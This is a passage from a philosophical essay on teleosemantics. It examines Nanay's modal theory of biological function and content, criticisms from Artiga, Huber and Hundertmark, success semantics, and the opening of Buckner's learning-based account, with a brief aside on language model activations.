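To make "would" more precise, Nanay uses David Lewis's 1973 account of counterfactuals, which are statements about what would be the case if something else were. Lewis's account relies on possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have been. Some of these worlds resemble the actual world more than others. "If she had struck the match, it would have lit" is true, roughly, when the match lights in the worlds most like ours in which she strikes it. Nanay does not require anyone to believe that other worlds exist, and he would accept a different account of counterfactuals.

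Marc Artiga, one of the theory's main critics, breaks the definition into three conditions. As Artiga (2014), in *The Modal Theory of Function Is Not about Functions*, presents it, a trait has the function of doing F at a certain time when:

1. there is a relatively close possible world in which the trait does F at that time;
2. in that world, its doing F contributes to the organism's inclusive fitness;
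3. that world is closer to the actual world than any other relatively close world in which the trait does F without contributing to fitness.

The last condition is a comparison of two distances. Among the relatively close worlds, F is a function when

d(F helps) < d(F does not help),

where d(F helps) is the distance from the actual world to the nearest world in which the trait does F and this helps, and d(F does not help) is the distance to the nearest one in which it does F to no purpose.

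Disease has destroyed the heart's muscle, so the nearest possible world in which that heart pumps is one in which the muscle is healthy and the pumping keeps the patient alive. Worlds in which it pumps uselessly, perhaps because the patient has lost all her blood, are further away. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and the heart malfunctions in the actual world because it does not pump. The propensity theory could not give this result.

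Nanay illustrates the comparison with his own left foot, which could serve as a paddle for swimming fast. Paddling is not a function of his foot, because in the nearest worlds where it does this, he has an ordinary swim that makes no difference to how many descendants he leaves. Swimming fast might increase his fitness by making him famous or attractive, but the worlds in which he is an Olympic swimmer are much further off. Nanay accepts that paddling may be a function of the feet of Michael Phelps, who won eight gold medals at the 2008 Olympics. Two people's feet can have different functions because functions belong to tokens.

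The comparison alone cannot exclude every absurd function. If scratching an ear killed approaching predators, it would help in nearly any world where that happened. Nanay rules out this function by saying that such worlds are not relatively close.

Much depends on how one describes F. Nanay notes that grasping in general may not be a function of his hand, because in the nearest world where the hand grasps something, it may do so for no useful purpose, but that grasping food when he is hungry is a function. He counts this precision as an advantage, but it weakens what he says about his foot. His foot could also paddle in an Olympic final, and in most worlds where it did, he would become famous. Once the description of an effect includes the helpful circumstances, almost any effect passes the comparison, and only the requirement that the world be relatively close can rule it out.

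Four years later, in *Teleosemantics without Etiology*, Nanay (2014) changed the definition to exclude the actual world and consider only the nearest of the other possible worlds. The earlier definition counted lucky effects as functions. No world resembles the actual world as closely as it resembles itself, so if a trait does something here that happens to help, the actual world satisfies all three conditions. Suppose a young woman's appendix becomes inflamed, and the scan reveals an early tumour in her kidney, which surgeons remove. The inflammation has saved her life, but nobody thinks becoming inflamed is a function of the appendix.

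This amendment doesn't solve the problem. Some of those other worlds differ from ours only in the position of a leaf on a distant tree. The scan reveals the tumour in those worlds too, and they are closer to ours than any world where the woman has an inflamed appendix and no tumour, so inflammation still passes the comparison. To exclude it, Nanay would have to require the effect to help in a good proportion of a wide range of circumstances, which would make his theory much more like the propensity theory.

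Swampman's heart is an easier case. Its pumping would keep him alive and able to have children, so pumping is its function from the moment he appears. If the lightning had produced a Swampman with a faulty heart valve, the valve would also have had a function, but it would have failed to perform it.

The modal theory also doesn't refer to a natural habitat, the notion that Garson thought brought history back into the propensity theory. Conley (2025) argues in *Functions and History* that Garson misinterprets the ahistorical theories in any case. But Nanay still has to say which circumstances matter, because his definition refers to relatively close worlds.

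### Which worlds are close enough?

An eye in a pitch-dark room isn't helping anyone to see, but it would be in a world that is the same except that somebody has switched on a light. Nanay thinks it sensible to treat that world as relatively close if the question is what an eye is for in a bedroom at night. He thinks this would probably not be sensible if all the photons in the universe had suddenly vanished. The eye is the same in both cases, but according to Nanay the explanatory project (what someone is trying to explain) differs, and this determines which worlds are relatively close.

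He describes two kinds of project. A biologist puzzled by an apparently useless structure may keep the structure as it is and look for surroundings in which it would help. Other biologists want to know about functions in one particular environment, so they keep the surroundings fixed and let the trait vary. Functions are then relative to an environment, as in Walsh's theory.

Nanay relies on this distinction when he answers an objection from Neander and Rosenberg. Many adults cannot digest lactose, the sugar in milk. Digesting it would help them, so the modal theory seems to imply that something in their gut is malfunctioning. Yet people of many ancestries normally lose this ability in childhood. More generally, suppose a trait now does F and a future mutation will enable it to do F\*, which is far more useful. Doing F\* would help, so the theory seems to imply that F\* is already the trait's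 function.

Nanay replies that whether F\* is a function of the trait depends on the explanatory project. If we want to know what the trait could do with its present structure, the worlds in which it has mutated don't count, and F\* isn't a function. If we want to know what could improve the organism's fitness in its present surroundings, those worlds do count, and F\* is a function. He regards this flexibility as a strength of the theory.

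The reply deals with the mutation but creates a problem that Nanay doesn't mention. A heart without living muscle cannot pump in any surroundings unless its structure changes. Keeping the trait's structure fixed therefore excludes the healthy version of the heart along with the mutation, and the ruined heart loses its function. Allowing the structure to vary restores that function, but it also restores F\*. Nanay needs a set of worlds that includes repairs and excludes improvements. He could easily tell the two apart by looking at the heart's ancestors or at other people's hearts, but his theory is supposed to use neither.

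Repairs are not always smaller changes than improvements, so they do not always produce closer worlds, though he might say that they do. A change in a single letter of DNA can cause an inherited disease that weakens the heart, and another single-letter change allows many adults of northern European ancestry to digest milk. Undoing the harmful change in one person would alter the world about as much as introducing the helpful change in another.

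Artiga makes a similar point with two birds. The kiwi's small wings are vestigial, meaning they once had the function of flight and have lost it. A sparrow with a severe genetic malformation has a wing that still has this function but cannot perform it. If the worlds in which these birds fly are about equally far away, then on Nanay's theory either both wings have the function of flight or neither does. Assuming equal distance favors Artiga, because a kiwi also lacks the keeled breastbone that anchors a flying bird's muscles, so it would have to change much more than the sparrow to fly. But it would be surprising if the size of the change always matched whether a trait was vestigial or defective. Nanay cannot appeal to the fact that most sparrows fly, because he would then be using facts about a type to determine a token's function. The same problem would arise for any counterfactual theory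 that considers one trait in isolation, however it measures the distance between worlds.

### Too many functions and too few

Nightingales please people by singing. Artiga supposes that in some nearby worlds people reward them with food, which would make pleasing people a function of the song. The example isn't entirely convincing, because actual nightingales please many people who never feed them, and a world where this continues is closer than one where those people do feed them. Noses that hold up glasses are a better example, because a short-sighted driver benefits from this effect of her nose in the actual world and in practically every nearby world.

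Artiga adds some effects that follow from physics. Spiders are so light that falls seldom injure them, and gravity brings a kokanee salmon back to the water after it leaps. Both effects are good for the animal in all nearby possible worlds, but biologists would not normally say that a spider's lightness is for surviving falls or that a salmon has the function of falling back down.

Nanay accepts that his notion of function has a lot to do with usefulness, which he distinguishes from use. What someone uses a thing for depends on the actual world, whereas what it is useful for also depends on nearby worlds. Artiga agrees, but thinks that function is just as different from usefulness. Ranking worlds in a new way would not meet this objection, since these effects help in almost every world. They are a problem for any theory that treats every reliably helpful effect as a function, as the sound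 of the heartbeat was for the propensity theory.

The definition also leaves out functions that seem obvious. Suppose disease has damaged both a man's retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and the optic nerve that carries signals from it to the brain. In the nearest world in which his retina responds to light, the nerve is still damaged, so the response does him no good. By this definition, then, responding to light isn't a function of his retina. If surgeons repaired only the nerve, the retina would gain that function without changing.

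The eye in the dark avoids this problem because it can't respond without light, and in any world where it does respond, the response is useful. If the nerve is damaged, however, the retina can still respond without any benefit to the organism. Nanay's definition therefore handles a missing input well, but it goes wrong when the fault lies between what the trait does and the benefit to the organism.

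Artiga thinks explanatory projects don't help here. They could help if someone interested only in the retina disregarded every world with a damaged nerve. But the "relatively close" worlds would then exclude some very close worlds and include more distant ones. As Hundertmark points out, we disregard the film around a sugar cube when we call the cube soluble, but we take a knight's armour into account when we judge whether the knight is vulnerable. Nanay needs to treat the damaged nerve like the film, and he needs a reason to do so.

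Bigelow and Pargetter judged each organ on the assumption that the rest of the body was healthy. A counterfactual theory other than Nanay's could make the same assumption and might then avoid the retina objection to his definition, provided that it could say what a healthy body is without relying on history.

In *The Modal Theory of Function*, Huber (2013) raises a similar objection from molecular biology. His example is p53, a gene that suppresses tumours and often fails in cancer. The protein it produces can cause a cell to destroy itself. Huber argues that, other things being equal, causing this would not contribute to the organism's fitness, and that the modal theory therefore implies that p53 lacks a function biologists have established. A body does gain nothing when a healthy cell dies, but Nanay could describe the function more narrowly, as destroying damaged cells, just as he says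 that a hand is for grasping food when its owner is hungry.

Another of Huber's arguments is harder to answer. Whether p53 suppresses a tumour depends on the protein's concentration, so nobody can work out what one molecule would contribute without considering others of the same type. Nanay wanted to define a token's function without mentioning types, and this case means he cannot always do so. The modal theory is still not circular, because chemists can identify a protein by its amino acid sequence without knowing what it is for. Huber took the case as a reason to revise the theory rather than abandon it.

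In 1979, Lewis proposed that a possible world's closeness to ours depends mainly on how large a violation of natural law it would take to turn our world into that one, and on how much of history the two worlds share exactly. *Biological modalities* (Huber 2017) raises two problems for applying this ranking to biology. One is the practical problem that worlds are too big and too numerous for anyone to rank this way, and that in many cases nobody could know the correct order.

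The other problem is that physical differences can be a poor guide to biological ones. Cells read DNA in groups of three letters called codons. Changing GAG to GAA leaves the protein unchanged, because both codons stand for the same amino acid. Changing GAG to TAG also replaces one letter, but it ends the protein at that point. Huber argues that the two changes are the same size on Lewis's ranking. The more disruptive change can even rank as closer. Changing TCA to AGC replaces all three letters but keeps the same amino acid, while changing TCA to TAA replaces only one letter and ends the protein.

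Huber suggests measuring closeness by the edits that would turn one stretch of DNA into another. Researchers can calculate this, which would solve the practical problem. But a simple count of changed letters would give the same order in the codon examples, so the measure would also have to weight some edits more than others.

Neither problem refutes counterfactual theories in general, and Nanay has said he isn't committed to Lewis's account. But a replacement for that account would have to rank worlds by differences that matter biologically. If what matters biologically depends on what an organism's parts are for, we cannot use the ranking to define functions.

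### Baboons and butterflies

When two male baboons fight, one sometimes picks up an infant. John Deag and John Crook, who studied the behaviour in Barbary macaques, suggested in 1971 that carrying the infant protects the male, because an opponent who risks hurting the infant may provoke the females to attack. In 1981 Curt Busse and William Hamilton suggested that carrying protects the infant. The carrier is usually a long-term resident who could be the father, and his opponent is usually a recent arrival who might kill the infant.

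On the modal theory the behaviour has both functions, because both effects would increase the male's fitness. Nanay proposes deciding which is more important by asking whether the male would still have benefited from picking up an infant that was not his own. If so, self-defence is probably the main function, and if not, parental care seems more important. He admits that primatologists cannot observe counterfactual cases, but says they can compare similar incidents that did occur.

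Artiga thinks that researchers settle such questions differently. They would want to know whether the males are related to the infants they carry, how newcomers behave and when the carrying occurs. If they found that the behaviour had evolved as parental care, and that carrying an infant doesn't make an attack less likely, they would conclude that self-defence is not one of its functions. But on the modal theory, self-defence is one of its functions if there are nearby worlds in which carrying an infant does deter attackers, and this always helps.

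Many butterflies have wing markings that look like eyes. Biologists have suggested that these eyespots frighten predators, direct their attacks to less vulnerable parts of the body or help to attract mates. Each effect would be useful, so the modal theory implies that the eyespots have all three functions and that biologists have nothing left to investigate.

Artiga goes too far when he concludes that biologists have no interest in what would have happened. In an experiment published in 2005, Adrian Vallin and colleagues painted over the eyespots of some peacock butterflies and put the butterflies in a room with blue tits. The birds killed 13 of the 20 butterflies with hidden eyespots, but only 1 of the 34 with visible eyespots. This is good evidence about what would happen to a butterfly if it had no eyespots.

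Vallin and colleagues compared butterflies with and without visible eyespots to find out what the eyespots do, but Nanay's definition requires a different counterfactual. To apply it, we assume that the eyespots frighten birds and ask whether this would help the butterflies. It almost certainly would, even if no bird has ever taken any notice of the eyespots.

A counterfactual theory could consider only the effects that a trait would actually have in suitable conditions. There would then be something for the experiment to discover. But the ruined heart would not pump in any conditions, so it would lose its function unless the theory counted repairing the heart as a change in conditions. The theory would then again need a way to distinguish repairs from improvements.

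### Whose interests count?

Nanay can answer many counterexamples by saying that the worlds they depend on are irrelevant to the explanatory project. Artiga asks whose project this is. If everyone's interests count equally, a heart may have a function for one person and none for another, and the human appendix may have a function for anyone with the right interests. Two biologists who seemed to disagree about a function might just have different interests.

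Artiga thinks that if scientists' interests alone determine which worlds are relevant, the theory assumes what it is supposed to explain. Scientists are more interested in the heart's pumping than in its thudding because they already regard pumping as its function. A theory of function should explain what is special about pumping, and it cannot do so if the choice of worlds already reflects scientists' opinions about what hearts are for.

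Artiga also finds an ambiguity in the idea that functions depend on explanatory projects. The pancreas releases both hormones and digestive juice. A specialist in hormones will mention one function and a specialist in digestion the other, but both can agree that it has the two functions. Similarly, in Nanay's example, the eyelid blinks and thereby keeps the eye moist, and which of these a researcher calls its function may depend on whether the research concerns the eyelid or the eye. That much is uncontroversial, but it doesn't follow that a researcher's interests determine whether the eyelid has either function.

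Nanay could answer part of Artiga's dilemma by treating the set of relevant worlds as Weber (2017) treats goals. In *How objective are biological functions?*, Weber criticises John Searle's argument that functions exist only because people value life and survival. On Weber's analysis, a statement about function relates an organ, an activity, a type of system and a goal state such as survival, and it is true or false only once someone specifies the goal. Similarly, once someone specified the set of worlds, it would be true for everyone that the eye has a certain function relative to worlds with light, even though people's interests would affect which question they asked.

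Scientists also don't always have to know an organ's function before they choose the worlds. A biologist can decide to keep an animal's anatomy fixed and vary its surroundings without any view about what its organs are for. But neither this approach nor the opposite one, which varies the anatomy and keeps the surroundings fixed, implies both that the ruined heart has its function and that the trait that has yet to mutate lacks F\*. Anyone who picks worlds case by case to get both results must already have an idea of what each trait is for, and Artiga's charge of circularity is justified there.

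If Nanay's theory made functions relative to a set of worlds, it would also have the same drawback as Walsh's in explaining content. An animal's inner state could be about something relative to one set of worlds but about nothing relative to another.

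## Can what a state would contribute fix what it is about?

Artiga thinks Nanay's theory describes a kind of usefulness rather than function, but he allows that this property may have interesting applications. Explaining content could be one of them. An inner state may be useful to an animal if it carries information about one thing and useless if it carries information about another, and perhaps that difference determines what the state is about.

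### Function plus indication

Nanay summarises teleosemantics as the view that to represent X is to have the biological function of indicating X. He uses "indicating" to mean being reliably caused by something, without Dretske's requirement that the probability be one. This summary leaves "function" undefined, so different theories of function yield different theories of content.

On the etiological theory, a mental state M represents X if and only if M's indicating X contributed to the fitness of the organism's ancestors. On the modal theory, M represents X if and only if M's carrying information about X would contribute to the organism's own fitness. In terms of possible worlds, the modal version requires that

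d(M carries information about X, and this helps) < d(M carries information about X, and this does not help),

where d is again the distance from the actual world to the nearest relatively close world of that kind, leaving out the actual world itself. Swampman's states can then have content as soon as he walks out of the swamp, because information about his surroundings would help him as much as it would have helped Davidson.

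### Reaching for a cup

Suppose the woman who heard drops on her window is now at breakfast and reaches for her cup while reading the paper. Something in her brain has to set the direction of her hand, the width of her grip and the force of the lift. Nanay calls states that directly guide an action "pragmatic representations". They represent, usually unconsciously, what he calls "action-properties", which here are the cup's location, size and weight.

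Suppose a woman is reaching for her cup, and a brain state M sends her hand to a spot 20 centimetres left of her plate. If M occurred when the cup was at that spot, her hand would find it, and people who get their drinks do better than people who don't. If M occurred when the cup was on the right, her hand would still go left and close on nothing. So M represents the cup as being on the left. In some possible worlds her brain is wired differently and M sends her hand to the right, but these are further from the actual world than worlds where only the cause of M is different, so comparing distances gives the correct answer.

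Now she puts on goggles that shift everything she sees to the left. The cup is straight in front of her, but M occurs, and her hand misses. M misrepresents the cup's position, because its function is to carry the information that the cup is on the left, and here it fails to do so.

The result depends on what carrying information means. *Functions and mental representation* considers a definition on which M indicates C when P(C | M) > P(C), and describes misrepresentation as indicating something other than what M has the function of indicating. The goggles case fits this description, because while she wears them M makes it more likely that the cup is straight ahead. But suppose that without the goggles M is right 19 times out of 20. Then P(C | M) is 0.95, far above the chance of finding a cup at that spot at any given moment, so M still indicates a cup on the left on the one occasion when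 no cup is there. M would be performing its function while being false, so the description doesn't cover an isolated slip. To treat the slip as an error, we have to require M to carry correct information on each occasion.

It is harder to say whether M is about a cup or a cup-shaped surface. In nearly every close world, a cup-shaped surface on a breakfast table belongs to a cup, so information about either would help. The surface belongs to something else only in stranger worlds, such as one where someone has put out a plaster model. The definition therefore gives M both contents. Teleosemanticists have long argued about a similar case, the frog that snaps at passing flies. Its inner state might be about flies, food, or small dark moving things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in discussing the frog that a content would not be a natural fact if it depended on how we choose to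 describe the function.

Nanay replies that pragmatic representations have only one use. Other theories have to choose between the function of the system that produces a state and the function of the system that uses it, but for pragmatic representations both systems have the function of indicating action-properties. Nanay (2012), in *Success semantics*, illustrates a consequence with Judy, who wants to slap Archibald Leach, better known as Cary Grant. Slapping Leach takes exactly the same movement as slapping Grant, so the same state guides it, and that state represents where the man's face is and which way it is turned, but not who he is. By the same reasoning, M represents the location, size and weight of something without representing it as a cup. If M guided her hand to a plaster model with the right size and weight, M would be correct, and only her belief that it was a cup would be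 false.

That seems acceptable for a state that only guides a hand, but there is another candidate for what M is about. M also carries information about the pattern of light on her retinas, and this helps her too, because her brain can locate the cup only through that light. Yet M should be about the cup's location, not the light. Neander's solution is that the visual system was selected for responding to the light as a means of responding to the object. Nanay cannot use that solution because it appeals to selection, and his definition gives no other reason to prefer the object to the light.

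### Why the theory leaves out beliefs

Nanay applies his theory only to pragmatic representations. He says he isn't sure what function beliefs have, or whether they have the function of indicating anything. One reason he gives for excluding them is a common objection to teleosemantics, that a belief about the differences between iPhones and BlackBerries cannot have contributed to the fitness of anyone's ancestors. But this objection applies to the etiological version. On the modal version, the belief would only need to be capable of helping the person who has it now.

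A better reason is that beliefs have many uses. If the woman believes there is coffee in the cup, she may drink it, move it away from her laptop or offer it to a guest, and whether this benefits her depends on what else she believes and wants. M, by contrast, only guides her hand. States like M also occur in animals and small children, who may have no complex beliefs but can still chase things or run away from them.

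Nanay argues that these states are not simply a primitive sort of belief. People who throw a basketball while wearing goggles that shift their view to the left miss at first, then learn to hit the basket. When they take the goggles off, they miss again and need several more throws to recover. During the recovery, their beliefs about where the basket is stay the same, so whatever is changing to improve their aim is not a belief. He also mentions an illusion in which a poker chip looks larger when smaller chips surround it. People misjudge the chip's size, but in an experiment by Salvatore Aglioti and colleagues, published in 1995, the illusion hardly affected their grip when they picked it up. Other researchers have questioned the conditions of that experiment.

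The restriction matters a great deal for a system whose states mostly serve language. In a language model, the nearest counterparts to M are presumably the activations that most directly determine the next word. They have to be right about the text, for instance about whether a quotation is still open or whether the subject of the sentence is plural. Even if we found a substitute for fitness, these activations would be about the sentence the model is writing, not the rain it describes. Any activations that were about rain would be more like beliefs, which Nanay's theory does not cover. The theory would apply more naturally to a model that steers a robot arm, or perhaps to one that edits files and has to find the right line.

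### Stupid actions

Successful actions can be bad for the person who performs them. Someone who drinks a cup of poison without spilling a drop has located the cup correctly. Nanay calls this the Problem of Stupid Actions. In his main example, somebody throws a hand grenade at him. He catches it because his brain has correctly represented its location and size, and he dies as a result. Carrying this information has not contributed to his fitness, so Nanay's theory seems to imply that his brain never represented the grenade's location.

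He replies that nearby worlds, not the actual one, determine the content. In some of those worlds he ducks, which also requires information about where the grenade is. The problem in the actual world is that the representation is connected to the wrong beliefs and desires.

But this ignores how close the worlds are. A world where he still catches the grenade and dies, but with one hair out of place, is closer to the actual world than any world where he ducks. The definition therefore still implies that the state does not represent the grenade's location, unless his explanatory project excludes the worlds where he catches it. It is also doubtful that the same state could guide both catching and ducking. Catching moves the hand towards the grenade and ducking moves the head away from it, and his treatment of Judy's slap suggests that whether two such states are the same depends on the movement.

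Nanay even describes the representation as malfunctioning when he catches the grenade. But its function is supposed to be carrying information about the grenade, and it does that very well.

### Ancestors without selection, and success without fitness

Marshall Abrams's *Teleosemantics without Natural Selection* (2005) instead bases functions on how traits affected ancestors' chances, whether or not selection followed, as does *Probabilistic Foundations of Teleology and Content*. Selection needs variation, so it could not have favored states like M if all the woman's ancestors had them. Those ancestors would still have fared worse without such states, so the theory can give M a function where a strict selectionist might hesitate to. But it does not help Swampman, because he has no ancestors.

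Success semantics needs neither ancestors nor fitness. It goes back to the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wrote in 1927 about a chicken that avoids a certain kind of caterpillar. The chicken's behaviour is useful if and only if the caterpillars are poisonous, and Ramsey suggested that we might call such behaviour a belief that they are poisonous. In 1990 J. T. Whyte extended the idea to all beliefs. On his account, C is the truth condition of a belief B when, for any desire D,

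if C holds, the action that B and D together cause will fulfil D.

For example, the woman believes that there is coffee in her cup. She drinks it if she wants to stay awake, and pours it over a sheet of paper if she wants the paper to look old. Decaffeinated coffee would stain the paper but wouldn't keep her awake, and a dissolved caffeine tablet would keep her awake but not stain the paper. The more desires we consider, the fewer conditions would guarantee success in every case, and the closer we get to the condition that there is coffee in the cup. A cup-shaped lump of plaster would satisfy neither of her desires. The grenade is no problem either, because a person who wants to catch it and does so has succeeded.

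Whyte's formula assumes that desires already have content, since otherwise nothing would count as fulfilling them. Papineau, whose theory of belief resembles Whyte's, explains the content of desires by their history. On his view, a desire is for whatever effect led past selection or learning to favour it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people also have desires that could never have been favoured in this way, such as the desire to bury a broken iPhone under a magnolia tree, or to die. Replacing past benefits with future ones would not explain the desire to die. Success semantics therefore cannot explain the content of a whole mind without help from another theory.

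Even for beliefs, truth does not always lead to success. The woman may be right that there is coffee in the cup but wrong about where she left the cup. Defenders reply by comparing many actions, much as one solves simultaneous equations. Her belief about the coffee combines with different beliefs on different occasions, and its truth condition is whatever must hold on all of them for the belief to contribute to success.

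Unforeseen obstacles are a harder problem for the theory. A person's beliefs may all be true, but if someone has glued her cup to the table, she still won't get her coffee. Whyte replied that anyone who acts also believes that nothing is in the way, and that this belief is false when there is glue. Nanay objects that people often act when they think they only have a chance of succeeding, and that thought can be true even if the action fails. If we instead define the extra belief as whatever must be true for the action to succeed, the theory becomes trivial.

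Jérôme Dokic and Pascal Engel proposed that the belief that nothing stood in the way is implicit, in the sense that someone who succeeds in an action would be justified in holding it. But González de Prado Salas (2018) points out in *Still Unsuccessful* that this supplies the belief only when the action succeeds. Whyte needs a false belief to explain why an action fails.

Partial beliefs create a further difficulty. In *Success Semantics and Partial Belief*, Ida is only half convinced of something and accepts a free bet that pays $500 if it is false. Her action will succeed if it is false, but that can hardly be what she half believes. Defenders reply that the content of a partial belief is whatever would guarantee success if the person held the belief fully.

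Nanay keeps Ramsey's idea but again restricts it to pragmatic representations, and asks only that correctness make success more likely:

P(success | M is correct) > P(success | M is incorrect).

This must hold whatever else is going on in the person's mind. If M is right about the cup's location, the woman might have a 95 per cent chance of grasping it, and if M is wrong, a 5 per cent chance. Success is no longer guaranteed, so an occasional exploding cup doesn't refute the theory. (If a state raises the chance of reaching for the cup and also of grasping it, he takes the largest such action, of which the others are parts.)

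González de Prado Salas argues that obstacles are still a problem for this version, and they might be, because the absence of glue also makes her more likely to lift the cup, whatever she thinks. If M represents every condition that raises the chance of success, then it represents the absence of glue and of everything else that could go wrong.

Combining success with indication would avoid this. M would be different if the cup were somewhere else, but not if someone had glued it down, so M doesn't indicate the absence of glue. The combination also rules out the pattern of light on her retinas. M indicates that pattern, but given the cup's location, the light makes no further difference to whether the hand M is guiding will close on the cup. We could then say that M represents the condition that it indicates and that itself makes the difference to success. This is more precise than either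 of Nanay's accounts, and it uses no history. It still depends on which circumstances we consider, since M might not indicate the cup's location in a house full of trick mirrors.

Peter Godfrey-Smith has a more general worry about defining content by success. We often explain people's success by saying that their beliefs were true, and this explanation seems empty if true beliefs are by definition the ones that lead to success. *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* replies that such explanations can be good, and that they require a link between content and success. The worry is less serious for the combined account anyway, because M indicated the cup's location, which is a fact about how M came about and helps explain why her hand reached the cup.

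### Using minds to explain minds

On Nanay's theory, which worlds are relevant depends on the explanatory project, and Artiga thinks this makes Nanay's account of content circular. Having an explanatory project means wanting to understand something, which is already a state with content. If such projects help to determine functions, and functions determine content, then the theory explains content partly by appeal to states that already have it. Hundertmark reports the same concern. This is also why a trackpad's function, which depends on an engineer's intentions, could not explain original intentionality.

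Even apart from the circularity, this view has a strange consequence. When a toad snaps at a beetle, what its inner state is about would depend partly on what biologists want to explain, even though toads caught beetles for millions of years before there were any biologists.

Nanay could reply that his theory covers only pragmatic representations. A biologist's interests consist of beliefs and desires, whose content Nanay does not claim to explain, so his account is not strictly circular. But this reply undermines his reason for starting with simple states. He borrows the idea of a modest theory from Godfrey-Smith. Such a theory explains the most basic representations first so that later theories can build on them. A scientist's curiosity about toads is not basic. If the content of the toad's state depends on that curiosity, we cannot use states like the toad's to explain how scientists come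 to have thoughts.

Nanay could also accept that content is relative. Artiga notes that Nanay never says whether a trait has a function outright, with explanatory interests helping to determine it, or has functions only relative to a context. The relative version can avoid the circle in the way Weber's treatment of goals suggested. Once someone has specified a set of worlds, it is a fact whether the toad's state would help by carrying information about beetles in the nearest of them.

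For this to work, content has to be relative to sets of worlds rather than to explanations, because an explanation has content of its own, which would be relative to a further explanation, and so on without end. A set of worlds isn't about anything, so it avoids this regress.

However, the relative version makes content far too easy to get. Suppose we choose a set containing only worlds where the toad's state carries information about the phase of the moon and where this helps the toad. Relative to that set, the state represents the phase of the moon. If we can choose any set of worlds, almost any state can represent almost anything. Nanay would need a reason to prefer some sets to others, and if the reason is that people find them more interesting, the account is circular again.

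The remaining possibility is that facts about the creature and its surroundings determine which worlds count. Here Hundertmark applies his dilemma about dispositions. On Nanay's theory, some part of the brain must be disposed to increase the animal's fitness when the representation carries the right information. If we judge this disposition by the animal's actual body and surroundings, the content is too easily lost. In a protected enclosure where keepers feed the animals and breed them artificially, what an animal does might make no difference to its fitness. Its pragmatic representations would then have no content. Nanay holds that these representations distinguish actions from mere bodily movements, so a tiger in such an enclosure could not pounce on its food, but only move as if it were pouncing.

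If we judge the disposition by standard conditions instead, the tiger's states keep their content, but Hundertmark argues that natural selection makes those conditions standard, so the account depends on history again. He presents this as the most plausible reading, not as a proof, and invites defenders of ahistorical theories to supply another. One of his own examples suggests that they might appeal to the disposition itself, which determines the conditions for testing it. We test whether aluminium is a superconductor (conducts electricity without resistance) at about −272 °C, but we don't call water fragile just because it would shatter at that temperature. Selection doesn't set the conditions for testing aluminium, since metals have no history of selection.

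Timothy Schroeder's theory of content offers a candidate for such a disposition. On his view, as Hundertmark describes it, a part has a function when a system regulates it by using feedback to bring its present state closer to a goal state, much as the body regulates its temperature. An inner state represents what the system regulates it to correspond to. The goggles illustrate how this could work. The thrower's brain adjusts after each miss and stops adjusting when the ball goes in, not when a particular pattern of light reaches the eye. The corrections therefore favour the basket's location as the content, without appeal to anyone's explanatory interests.

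Hundertmark objects that regulation can stop while content remains. In the dark, or after an injury to the optic nerves, a person's visual system can't correct its states, but the person can still hallucinate or picture things. Anjan Chatterjee and Helen Southwood reported in 1995 that some people with damage to the visual areas at the back of the brain could still form visual images. Schroeder's defenders might answer that the relevant conditions are those in which feedback gets through, a restriction that doesn't depend on selection or anyone's interests. But feedback can also mislead. If a prankster moved the basket after every throw, the thrower's brain would make the wrong corrections, and Schroeder's defenders would have to explain why those corrections don't count. Cameron Buckner's theory, which bases content on the errors that a creature would learn from in the future, faces the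 same problem.

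## Can the ability to learn from future errors fix what a state is about?

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, ties what a state is about to the mistakes its owner would notice and learn from. His theory is forward-looking but does not mention fitness. It grew out of an account by Dretske based on what a creature has already learned.

### How learning gives a state its job

On the podcast Brain Inspired, Buckner explains Dretske's account with a water bottle. A man has a brain state, N, that occurs whenever he sees his bottle. He learns that reaching for the bottle gets him a drink, and as a result N comes to control his reaching, a process Dretske called recruitment. Seeing the bottle triggers N today, but N causes reaching rather than some other movement because N indicated the bottle while the man was learning. This earlier fact, which Dretske called the structuring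 cause of the behaviour, gives N the function of indicating the bottle and lets N's content help explain what the man does. Because N has this function, it misrepresents if a look-alike bottle later triggers it.

Buckner thinks this account cannot provide both definite content and enough room for error. If N had to be perfectly reliable during learning, as Dretske's strict definition of indication requires, then N's content is whatever was there every time. But then the man made no errors while learning, and he can go wrong only after he leaves the circumstances in which he learned. Real learners make mistakes throughout. They settle for cues that are good enough, and experts keep improving their judgement for decades, so there may be no point at which learning stops and error can begin. Slater's dissertation on Fodor and Dretske, *Naturalizing Semantics*, also concludes that Dretske's appeal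 to learning fails to make misrepresentation possible.

If N only has to be fairly reliable, errors can occur during learning, but too many things then qualify as its content. Imagine a young bird that pecks 100 times while it learns to feed, each time because of the same brain state. A small dark speck was in front of it every time, something edible 90 times and a fly 80 times. The state matches specks best, but if it is about specks, the bird has never made a mistake. Food matches the reward best, but the state was a less reliable sign of food than of specks. Dretske's account gives no rule for weighing one kind of match against the other.

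Dretske had tried a different solution in 1986, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with his example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets, which steer them down to the oxygen-free sediment where they thrive. The bacteria have no other way to find it, so nothing determines whether the magnets have the function of indicating oxygen-free conditions or just magnetic north. Dretske proposed that a creature could represent a distant condition, rather than the cue it uses to detect it, if it could learn any number of new cues for that condition, because no fixed list would then include every cue it might come to use. Buckner builds on this idea, and his acknowledgements mention that as a graduate student he insisted to Dretske that the 1986 view was nearer the truth than the 1988 one.

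### Where the corrections lead

To explain how a creature could detect its own mistakes, Buckner uses a model by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that is central to memory. The system receives a stream of fairly simple signals, from detectors for such things as feathers, quacking and floating. It groups these signals into clusters and uses the clusters to predict which signals will come next. Suppose it meets a plastic decoy on a pond. The decoy looks enough like a duck to activate the duck cluster, so the system predicts floating with a strength of 1 and quacking with a strength of 0.9. The decoy floats but stays silent. If we measure the error by adding up the squared differences, it is

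(1 − 1)² + (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

The system then adjusts the cluster to make such an error less likely, perhaps by giving quacking more weight. Nobody has to tell it that the object was a decoy. The calculation involves only the signals the system predicted and those that arrived, not ducks themselves.

A cluster that matches a real grouping in the environment produces few errors, so it tends to stay as it is, while a poor one keeps changing. The network also has too few internal units to keep a separate cluster for everything, so it merges clusters that predict the same outcomes. Over time, its clusters settle on kinds of things whose properties regularly go together, such as ducks. Once a cluster is close enough to matching one of these kinds, further learning will almost always bring it closer.

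Buckner uses F for the combination of signals that a state indicates now, and F+ for the property at the stable point. In an environment E, state N is about F+ if properly functioning error-correction learning makes it systematically likely that N will come to indicate F+ better, provided that learning changes N at all. Roughly,

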